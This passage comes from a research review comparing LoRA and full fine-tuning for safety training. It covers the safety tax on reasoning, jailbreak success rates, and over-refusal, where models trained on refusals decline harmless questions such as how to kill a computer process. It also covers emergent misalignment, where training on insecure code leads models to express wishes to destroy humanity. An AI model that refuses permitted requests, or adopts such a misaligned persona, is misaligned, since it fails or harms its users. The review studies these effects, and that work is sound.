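The models are also small and mostly old. The largest model in these direct comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and the sequential studies used BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019. Longer pretraining can make a model forget more during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where the loss rises more steeply as its weights change. Newer models have usually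 trained on far more text, so they could lose more under either method, and the gap between the methods could be different.

Finally, researchers have to give models trained with either method the same retention tests, and those tests have to cover the abilities that matter. Biderman and colleagues measured common sense and school science, Sawada and Goyal measured loss on several kinds of text, and Yang and colleagues counted questions the model had previously answered correctly. A model could do well on all of these and still have lost its ability to reason through a long problem or its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

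## Safety training with each method

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, LoRA usually preserves more of its other abilities than full fine-tuning on the same examples. Two research teams found this in 2025, one with reasoning models and the other with ordinary chat models. The low rank of the update may not be the reason, because neither team reported a learning rate search for each method, and rewriting the training data can bring much of the same benefit. A model that refuses too much can also get the same safety scores as a careful one.

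### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers often teach a model to reason first and to refuse harmful requests afterwards, and the second stage can undo part of the first. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this loss its name. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, $\theta_0$, to the model after it, $\theta$:

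$$\text{safety tax} = \max\{0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\}$$

Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-weight Qwen chat model, for five passes on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response has the same one-line thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses include long reasoning before the answer. The reasoning score below averages results on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

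| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal restored its safety but left it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain reduced its reasoning ability less, but also improved its safety less.

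A lower score can reflect refusals as well as lost reasoning ability, and a model that refuses a problem may still know how to solve it. DirectRefusal contains only harmful requests, so a model can fit it perfectly by refusing everything. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that their fully fine-tuned model often refused programming tasks. The usual test software hides this by starting each answer with a line that introduces a Python script, which pushes the model into writing code. They removed the line because it also stops reasoning models from thinking first. The measured safety tax therefore combines lost ability with misplaced refusals, both of which are bad for users.

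### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes and LoRA for ten, with a rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers. They tested the checkpoint from every pass on AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They measured safety with the harmful questions in StrongREJECT and saw the same pattern on a second set, BeaverTails.

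LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The 14B model did slightly worse on the programming tests, and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests.

Even smaller adapters were enough. Each MLP layer in these models has three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming tests. Restricting the adapter further to the middle 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers, which left about 300,000 trained parameters, made no difference on AIME and GPQA and little difference on programming. One reason such a small adapter is enough is that DirectRefusal requires the model to learn very little. A policy that distinguishes explaining how a poison works from helping someone use it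 could need a larger adapter.

The changes from full fine-tuning were much more complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured them by their stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with 50 equal singular values has a stable rank of 50. If one value is far larger than the others, the stable rank is close to 1. For the fully fine-tuned 14B model, the stable rank of the weight change was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, compared with exactly 1 for a rank-1 adapter. Full fine-tuning evidently moved the weights in many directions that refusal didn't require, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that these extra changes damaged reasoning. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the extra changes could be harmless.

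### A linear model of the trade-off

To explain why a low rank might help, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a much simpler problem in which the whole model is one matrix $W$. The base task, which stands for reasoning, has an ideal matrix $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, and the new task, which stands for safety, has $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$. Inputs for the new task carry a signal of strength $s$ in some directions and noise of strength $\sigma$ in all the others. The loss on the new task is then

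$$L(W) = s^2\lVert P(W-\Theta_{\text{ft}})\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\lVert P^{\perp}W\rVert^2$$

where $P$ keeps the signal directions and $P^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. The first term is small when the model fits the new task. The second penalises every weight that responds to noise, and the weights for the base task all fall into this group. If full fine-tuning continues until the loss can't fall any further, it ends at $W = \Theta_{\text{ft}}$ and has erased the base task. The loss on the base task is then at least $C$, which is what a model would get by always answering zero.

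LoRA can change only $r$ directions. If the new task needs $r_{\text{ft}}$ of them, LoRA uses those to learn it and the excess, $\Delta = r - r_{\text{ft}}$, to erase the strongest directions of the base task. Each erased direction removes at most $\sigma_1^2$ from the sum of the squared singular values of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$. The share of the base task that LoRA erases is therefore at most $\Delta$ divided by the stable rank of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call its intrinsic dimension:

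$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta_{\text{base}})}$$

With an excess rank of 3, the loss on the base task is at most 2.5% of $C$ if the intrinsic dimension is 118.5, and at most 19% if it is 15.5. At a dimension of 1.2, the bound is larger than $C$ and guarantees nothing. The full bound has an extra term that vanishes as the noise weakens.

The result depends on several assumptions:

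- The signal directions of the two tasks are at right angles.
- Each task has some noise, but it is far weaker than the other task's signal.
- The largest singular value of $\Theta_{\text{base}}$, divided by the smallest nonzero one of $\Theta_{\text{ft}}$, is less than the new task's signal-to-noise ratio.
- The rank is high enough to fit the new task.
- Training starts from the ideal matrix for the base task and continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

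The result depends heavily on the assumption that training runs to the minimum. In this model, gradient descent learns the new task at a rate proportional to $s^2$ and erases the base task at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, full fine-tuning can remove 99% of the error in the new task's weights while the base task's weights shrink by less than 5%. Stopping there would leave a model that is good at both tasks. The theory shows that full fine-tuning is destructive if it runs for long enough, but real safety training often lasts only a few passes over the data.

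Xue and Mirzasoleiman also report that LoRA lost its advantage on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, where it didn't give a good trade-off between safety and performance on three tests of language understanding. They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, so it tolerates less excess rank. This is an intuitive guess, since they didn't measure either dimension. Results on larger chat models are evidence against this explanation.

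### Chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The safety data were about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses. Some full fine-tuning runs also included 12,000 general examples, the usual way to protect a model's other abilities. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Jailbreak success is the share of WildJailbreak test attacks that drew an unsafe response, and MT-Bench scores general conversation out of 10.

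| Training | Jailbreak success | MATH-500 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.05% | 71.2% | 7.65 |
| SFT, full, safety data only | 0.05% | 60.4% | 6.64 |
| SFT, full, mixed data | 16.25% | 61.4% | 6.80 |
| SFT, LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 70.2% | 7.64 |
| DPO, full, safety data only | 15.95% | 66.4% | 7.64 |
| DPO, full, mixed data | 29.95% | 69.2% | 7.66 |
| DPO, LoRA, safety data only | 29.40% | 71.6% | 7.71 |

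With SFT, LoRA was safer and better at mathematics than full fine-tuning on mixed data. It blocked fewer attacks than full fine-tuning on safety data alone, but the latter lowered the model's MATH-500 score by almost 11 points.

With DPO, LoRA preserved the model's mathematical ability but improved safety much less than full fine-tuning on the same data. Jailbreaks succeeded 29.40% of the time after LoRA and 15.95% after full fine-tuning. The model fully fine-tuned on mixed data was about as safe as the LoRA model on WildJailbreak and safer on the two other jailbreak tests. LoRA's advantage in safety training therefore depends partly on the training objective.

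The other models also show how hard it is to tell lost ability from refusal. After full SFT on safety data alone, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54.5% to 9.3% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%, but only from 68.6% to 66.3% on HumanEval. The MMLU scoring accepts an answer only if it starts with the correct letter, so the model had probably stopped giving letters rather than forgotten the facts. Mou and colleagues found in the outputs that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. LoRA kept the MMLU score at 53.5%.

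When Mou and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen model on safety data, its MATH-500 score fell from 74.8% to 59.4% with full SFT and to 71.0% with LoRA. Their best LoRA rank was 16, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results with rank 1 on a model of the same size. Mou and colleagues also found that too high a rank weakened safety and too low a rank did more harm to other abilities, which is roughly the reverse of what the linear model predicts. Both effects were slight, so neither study provides strong evidence for a particular rank.

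### Adapters as removable safety patches

Developers usually repeat safety training as testers find new jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues propose training a new LoRA adapter each time and treating it as a patch. They divided the 15 types of attack in their training data into three groups and added one group per round. On Qwen2.5-7B, the jailbreak success rate fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, 21.70% and 14.55% over the three rounds, while the MATH-500 score fell by one point. On Llama 3.1 8B, the jailbreak success rate fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point.

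The comparison run used full fine-tuning with DPO, and by the third round Llama's MMLU score had fallen by almost ten points. But the patches used SFT, so the comparison changed the objective as well as the update method. The rounds also drew on a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker would adapt to each patch.

A developer who keeps the adapter separate can remove a faulty patch by no longer loading the adapter, which restores the earlier model exactly. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a copy of the old weights. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) uses a second network to generate an adapter for whichever safety policies a customer selects. Training a separate model for every combination would quickly become impractical, since ten policies have 1,023 possible combinations.

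If a developer publishes the base model and the safety adapter as separate files, anyone who wants an unsafe model can leave out the adapter. Merging the adapter into the weights prevents this only if the base weights aren't available elsewhere. Users therefore need to know whether the adapter is already merged or has to be loaded separately.

### Whether safety has its own directions

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's success to the directions of its weight updates. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that an update at right angles to the original directions does not disturb the model's existing abilities.

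LoRA's random initialization alone could produce much of this result. An adapter's input directions come from $A$, which may stay close to its random starting values at a low learning rate, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Comparing eight directions with eight others in each of the 224 adapted matrices of a model like Llama 3.1 8B gives about 14,000 similarities, and the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. Low similarity may therefore have nothing to do with safety. However, Mou and colleagues also found that adapters trained on finance and code were more similar to the original directions and did more harm to general abilities, which chance can't explain.

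Shuttleworth and colleagues also described nearly orthogonal directions, which they called intruder dimensions and linked to forgetting. The two findings are compatible if a safety adapter is too weak for its new directions to rank among the strongest. Another experiment suggests that the angle matters less than Mou and colleagues believe. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed from a trained adapter everything that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original matrix. Safety fell, and they had to strengthen the remainder to restore it. The resulting trade-off was slightly better on three of the reasoning tests and slightly worse on HumanEval.

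Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They identified the directions in which alignment training had changed each model most. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the update in those directions. This preserved more of the mathematics gain than keeping an equally large random part, but it also preserved more of the harmful behaviour. Any change in these directions seems to have a large effect.

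In a second test, the team fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update in the supposed safety directions. Mathematical ability fell along with harmfulness. These experiments fine-tuned models that were already aligned, so they don't directly test a LoRA safety adapter. But they cast doubt on the assumption, shared by both explanations of LoRA's success, that refusal and other abilities lie in orthogonal directions.

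### Learning rates and training data

Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods. The best rate for LoRA is usually ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so this probably put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Mou and colleagues used the usual ratio, with 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. They chose it after seeing that full fine-tuning caused severe forgetting at high rates, but they don't report a systematic search. Full SFT still lowered their Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 15%. A badly chosen rate may exaggerate the safety tax, but it's unlikely to be the whole cause.

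Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, claim instead that LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman for this claim, but that paper found the two methods about equally safe. Their own experiments used fixed learning rates that differed by a factor of five. They propose starting $B$ from directions that differ between safe and unsafe responses, instead of from zero. On Gemma 2 9B this reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. The improved version is still a rank-16 adapter, so low rank can't have been the reason LoRA did worse.

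The training data may matter more than the update method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training hurts reasoning because the example responses usually come from another model or a person and don't read like the model's own (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*). They had s1.1-7B rephrase the DirectRefusal responses in its own words before training it on them.

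| Training | Reasoning score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full, original responses | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Full, rephrased responses | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| QLoRA, original responses | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| QLoRA, rephrased responses | 59.2% | 98.7% |

Rephrasing reduced the safety tax of full fine-tuning from 39 points to 9, and from 21 points to 8 on the 32B version of the model. A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss without using LoRA. Using less data also helps, and ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to raise the 7B model's safety score to 89.3%.

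QLoRA on the rephrased data did best overall, with no safety tax. But full fine-tuning used five times QLoRA's learning rate, although the usual rule is to use a tenth of it. Strangely, QLoRA on the original responses left all three safety scores exactly the same, so the adapter can hardly have changed the model, yet the same settings worked well on the rephrased responses. Xie and colleagues don't explain this.

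Later work hasn't settled the matter, because many researchers now use LoRA for safety training without comparing it to full fine-tuning. *HARC* (2026) compares several ways to strengthen refusal and uses LoRA for every one that involves training. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) describes a separate learning rate search for each training objective. The earlier comparisons weren't tuned this carefully, but every run in this paper also used LoRA. The 32B experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, so the largest direct comparison is at 14 billion weights.

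### Refusing harmless requests

Xie and colleagues also tested their fully fine-tuned models on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original s1.1-7B refused none of these. After training on DirectRefusal, it refused about half, often with the stock phrase from the training data. A third dataset, R1-ACT, trains the model to assess whether a request is harmful before it responds. The model answered 81.2% of the harmless questions after training on the full dataset, but only 43.8% after training on ten examples that were all harmful.

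Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-1 adapters worked well on the DirectRefusal dataset, but they didn't report over-refusal for either method. Mou and colleagues noted over-refusal only from reading outputs. LoRA's high scores on mathematics and programming show that it didn't make the models refuse everything. But ordinary mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

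Alderete and colleagues also tested their safety classifiers on harmless prompts with alarming wording. Across both update methods, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of these prompts, compared with 2–3% for an 8-billion-weight model that had only been given instructions. Deciding whether to flag a prompt is different from deciding whether to answer it, but these results give some reason for concern because they show that LoRA doesn't guarantee good judgement about borderline cases.

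### Honesty, sycophancy and character

Most of this evidence concerns refusal, which is unusually easy to teach because a short fixed response counts as success. Honesty and good judgement require different responses in different situations, so full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation could compare differently when used to teach them.

The thesis *GA-LoRA* examines one way that LoRA could distort training for several goals at once. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness each require different changes to the weights, and the adapter can make only the part of each change that lies within its limited space. Suppose it can make 80% of the change for honesty but only 20% of the change for harmlessness. A developer who weighted the goals equally would in effect be training for honesty four times as strongly as for harmlessness.

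The thesis tests a correction that measures these losses and reweights the goals, using DPO on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Models trained with the correction were generally better than those trained with standard LoRA at preferring the right answer in the preference data, especially on harmlessness. Results on separate alignment tests were mixed, so the distortion appears to be real, but its effect on behaviour is uncertain.

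Research on personality rarely compares the two methods directly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models became more sycophantic. The study used LoRA on four open models and full fine-tuning on GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so any difference between the methods cannot be separated from differences between the models. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes how to give three open models 11 different personas with DPO followed by SFT, but its purpose was to shape character, not to compare update methods.

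*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It describes SFT on Qwen3-8B with both methods. LoRA easily learned the format of a character's dialogue, such as how to mark actions and address other people, but learned little about the character's world and relationships. A higher learning rate taught it more but caused obvious overfitting, and the team chose full fine-tuning. The report gives no scores for this comparison, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an adapter may learn how an aligned assistant talks without learning the background knowledge behind its rules.

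## How later fine-tuning weakens or distorts alignment

A chat model often goes through more fine-tuning after its safety training, for example when a company adapts it to its own documents. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Very few studies have compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning affect refusals. For emergent misalignment, the most detailed comparison found a large difference between the two methods after training on insecure code, but little difference after training on bad medical advice. The training settings probably explain some of the difference on code.

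### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that full fine-tuning on harmless data could make chat models less safe, and that some methods that use less compute might reduce safety even more. Their finding led to many more studies, most of which use LoRA because it takes little compute to run many times.

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested four methods that train few weights: LoRA; IA3, which learns to rescale some of the signals inside each layer; and two methods that leave the layers unchanged and learn extra input vectors to put before the user's text. They chose the methods partly by popularity. Of the 49,982 adapters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose settings they could read, 48,007 used LoRA.

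The team trained 235 versions of four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on cleaned conversation data. LoRA and IA3 generally preserved safety better than the two input-vector methods. The starting model also made a large difference. Llama 3 8B stayed fairly stable, Qwen2.5 7B became slightly safer, Gemma 7B lost the most safety and Mistral 7B varied the most. Another 96 models, trained on programming examples, lost about as much safety overall as those trained on conversations. Changes were larger on particular subjects, such as child abuse and adult content, so a developer who checks only a total score could miss them.

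The training objective may matter as well. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on harmless tasks, using LoRA adapters for all of them. The objectives included SFT, DPO and ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones. They also included inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts ask for an unwanted behaviour so that the model associates it with the request. After training on 50,000 tokens or fewer, the models resisted jailbreaks about equally well. After longer training on mathematics, one well-known jailbreak succeeded most often against the SFT and DPO models and least often against the ORPO model.

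At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded against the ORPO model 8.7% of the time, but the model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. The inoculated model solved 73.5%, and jailbreaks succeeded against it 9.3% of the time. SFT and DPO also made the models agree more with statements that express manipulative or callous traits, while ORPO produced no significant change.

The ranking of objectives is less certain than these figures suggest. On average across all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against SFT models and 11.5% of the time against models trained with a penalty for drifting from the original. If the penalty protected models, the second rate should have been lower. On the other three datasets, the average success rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two percentage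 points. The ORPO models also trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers that the SFT models never saw, so the extra safety data may have helped them, but DPO used such pairs too without the same benefit.

### Judges that misread the answers

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured loss of safety depends heavily on when and how researchers test for it. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. For each combination, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of target modules, and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used the safety model Llama Guard 3 8B to judge the answers.

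Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell. After five passes, both 8-billion-weight models were on average about as safe as when they started. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which had given harmful answers to 27% of the prompts before training, usually became safer. Only the smallest Llama became more harmful on average. A researcher who stopped after one pass could therefore report a loss of safety that would have disappeared by the fifth. The models generally did best on the new task after the fifth pass, so a developer would be most likely to release them then. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

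Some of the apparent harm came from how Llama Guard, the judge model, scored answers. Each training answer in ARC, the multiple-choice science test, is a single letter, and models trained on it too heavily also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Answering "C" to a request for dangerous instructions gives no help, but Llama Guard marked many such answers as unsafe. The most accurate 4-billion-weight Qwen model trained on ARC had a measured harmfulness of 48.7%, but much of this may reflect lost conversational ability rather than a tendency to help with crimes.

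The judges' results also differed on ordinary answers. Llama Guard detects harmful content, while the judge from SORRY-Bench, one of the four prompt collections, detects compliance. A model can comply with a risky request by giving general safety information, so compliance was usually higher than harmfulness. For the smallest Llama trained on general instructions, harmfulness often fell from the first pass to the fifth while compliance rose.

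Changing the test prompts could also reverse a conclusion. After training on grade-school mathematics, the 8-billion-weight Llama was much safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts selected from BeaverTails. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking that answers are coherent before trusting a safety score, and use perplexity under the small language model GPT-2 as a rough check.

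### Projecting an update towards safety

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a way to repair an adapter after training, without any further training or data. It starts from the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its unaligned counterpart, usually the model before any post-training:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

The directions in $V$ stand for safety. The method projects the adapter's update $\Delta W$ onto them, which keeps the part of the update that lies along those directions and removes the rest. If $P$ is the projection, the new update is

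$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} P\,\Delta W & \text{if } \cos(\Delta W, P\,\Delta W) < \tau \\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The cosine measures how much the projection changes the update, and the developer chooses the threshold $\tau$. Suppose an update has a component of 3 along the safety directions and 4 at right angles to them. Its length is 5, and the cosine between the update and its projection is 3/5, or 0.6. SafeLoRA would keep only the component of 3 if the threshold were 0.7, but would keep the whole update if it were 0.5. The method applies this test to each matrix separately, so many matrices may keep their full updates.

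Hsu and colleagues reported that the method largely preserved safety even when the training data were malicious, and kept performance on the intended task when the data were mixed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got less consistent results on harmless data. The table compares their most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints in four of the 16 combinations they tested. Each cell gives task accuracy, then measured harmfulness.

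| Model and training data | Original | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, grade-school mathematics | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% |
| Qwen 4B, grade-school mathematics | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science with reasoning | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% |
| Qwen 4B, one-letter science answers | 78.2%, 27.0% | 86.9%, 48.7% | 85.9%, 5.8% |

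SafeLoRA helped in both mathematics comparisons, but made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model less accurate and less safe on science. In the last row, harmfulness fell by 43 points, but some of that fall may have occurred because the model went back to answering in sentences, which the judge could read properly.

The difference $V$ contains everything that post-training changed, including how the model formats an answer and follows instructions. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such directions carry both useful learning and harmful behaviour, so projecting onto them can discard some of what the adapter learned and keep some of what made it unsafe. The same calculation would work on a full fine-tuning update, but it requires the weights of both the aligned model and its unaligned counterpart, which many developers don't publish.

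### The missing comparison

Taraghi, Vennemeyer, Vishnubhotla and their colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their results can't establish whether LoRA preserves refusals better. *SPQR* (2025) directly compares the two methods, but in models that generate images. After harmless fine-tuning, models tuned with LoRA were often as safe as fully tuned ones or safer, and higher LoRA ranks weakened safety more. The proposed explanation is that a small update interferes less with safety behaviour that depends on many layers. That could also hold for language models, but refusing a request in words differs from avoiding unsafe images.

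Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared the two methods on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chat model. As a control for the harmful training described below, they trained it on secure programming examples. Both methods shifted the model's internal activity back towards that of the original model before post-training, and full fine-tuning shifted it nearly twice as far. But the training examples lacked the usual chat formatting, which could cause much of the shift, and they did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests.

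A proper comparison would have to follow both methods over several passes through the training data. If harmfulness rises and then falls, and LoRA learns more slowly, a test after two passes could measure the LoRA model when it is most harmful and the fully tuned model after its harmfulness has fallen. It would also need judges that can recognise meaningless answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code. The training examples paired ordinary programming requests with code that had security flaws, and the answers didn't warn about the flaws. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model fine-tuned with LoRA, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time.

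Drake and Eberstadt used 6,000 of the same insecure examples to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same data and number of steps, with learning rates of the same order of magnitude. The LoRA runs used a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer, with rank-stabilised scaling. They then asked each model the eight questions from the original work 100 times each and had another model judge each model's 800 answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

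| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code figures combine four runs per method. The figure for full fine-tuning on bad medical advice is the average of three runs, and the other medical figures come from one run each. The team also trained the base Qwen model, which had no chat training, and found the same pattern at lower rates on insecure code (1.8% with LoRA and 0.1% with full fine-tuning). Damage to the chat model's earlier alignment therefore can't be the whole explanation.

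The LoRA rate varied widely across five runs, at 4.8%, 5.1%, 5.5%, 2.9% and 0.1%. The LoRA model with the lowest rate was no worse than its secure-code control. The rate for full fine-tuning never exceeded 0.75%.

Rates this low depend on the judge's accuracy. One of the two researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 176. But the researcher agreed with only 60 of the judge's 80 misaligned labels. The researchers deliberately included many suspicious answers in the sample, so this isn't a reliable estimate of how often the judge raised false alarms in the main results. Even if a quarter of the misaligned labels there were also wrong, LoRA would still have produced about 2.6% misaligned answers, far more than full fine-tuning.

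The medical results show that full fine-tuning is not always safe. Training on openly harmful advice produced broad misalignment under both methods, at fairly similar rates. Fully tuned models also became misaligned after training on risky financial advice (13.9%) and dangerous advice about extreme sports (6.4%). Human or automated review would probably catch such data more easily than insecure code, because the harm is plain from the text.

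### A bad persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference on code with a "persona", a general pattern of bad behaviour that the model could already produce before this training. A model can learn to write insecure code by building a narrow skill or by becoming more like a bad character who would write such code. They propose that LoRA, which can change the weights in only a few directions, strengthens the persona because that is easier than building the narrow skill. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build the skill without the persona. Bad medical advice is so close to general bad behaviour that training on it with either method produces the general behaviour too.

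Subtracting the model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones gives a direction in the numbers passed between layers, which was used to look for the persona. Adding this direction to a model that had not had the harmful training produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction of the same size, so it has some causal effect. Training on insecure code moved the model along this direction with LoRA and in the opposite direction with full fine-tuning.

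They also tested whether moving along the direction would make the training examples easier to predict, as a shortcut should. In the untuned chat model, it reduced the loss on insecure code. After full fine-tuning it made almost no difference, which is consistent with the model having learned another solution. But before training it also reduced the loss on secure code, by about 70% as much, even though LoRA training on secure code did not produce misalignment, so a lower loss alone can't explain when the model takes the shortcut.

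Comparing ranks gave further support for the account. At a fixed learning rate, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The higher-rank models, which had more freedom to change during training, generally wrote insecure code more often.

Even a rank-1 adapter should have enough room to store the training data, so "limited capacity" can't mean a shortage of storage. On Qwen2.5-32B, an adapter on every layer has about 8.4 million weights for each unit of rank. At two bits per weight, the estimate that Thinking Machines used, a rank-1 adapter could hold nearly 17 million bits. The training examples contain at most about 6 million tokens, or roughly 6 million bits. The adapter is more likely limited by its restriction to one direction per matrix, or by the speed at which it learns. Drake and Eberstadt treat rank and the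 extent of training as a combined effect, because their higher-rank adapters also fitted the data better.

Interventions during training gave mixed results. In LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, removing the persona direction from the model's activations reduced misaligned answers to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when removing a random direction. Inoculation prompting, which presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, worked better, reducing misaligned answers from about 5% to zero in all three runs.

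With full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, pushing the model away from its persona direction during training instead raised misaligned answers from 19.2% to 28.4%, apparently because training compensated by moving the model further towards the persona. Pushing it in a random direction reduced them to 12.0%. The persona plays a part in the medical case too, but a developer can't assume that suppressing it will make a model safer.

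The evidence for a single, well-defined persona is also limited. Drake and Eberstadt built another persona direction from contrasting instructions, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model, and it could also induce misaligned answers. They had predicted that LoRA's weight changes would be concentrated along this direction, but they were not. Bad behaviour probably involves several related directions, and each kind of training uses a different mixture of them.

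### Learning rates and answers in code

The main runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, although LoRA's rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning. If these rates trained the fully tuned models more strongly, those models might have learned to write insecure code so thoroughly that they stopped producing other kinds of bad answer.

After the main full fine-tuning run, the model answered 702 of the 800 questions with code, although none of them was about programming. It gave only 87 coherent prose answers, one of which was misaligned. Counting misaligned answers out of all 800 makes such a model look better aligned than one that still answers normally, so the table also gives the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned. Each row is a single run.

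| Method | Learning rate | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00001 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.00003 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
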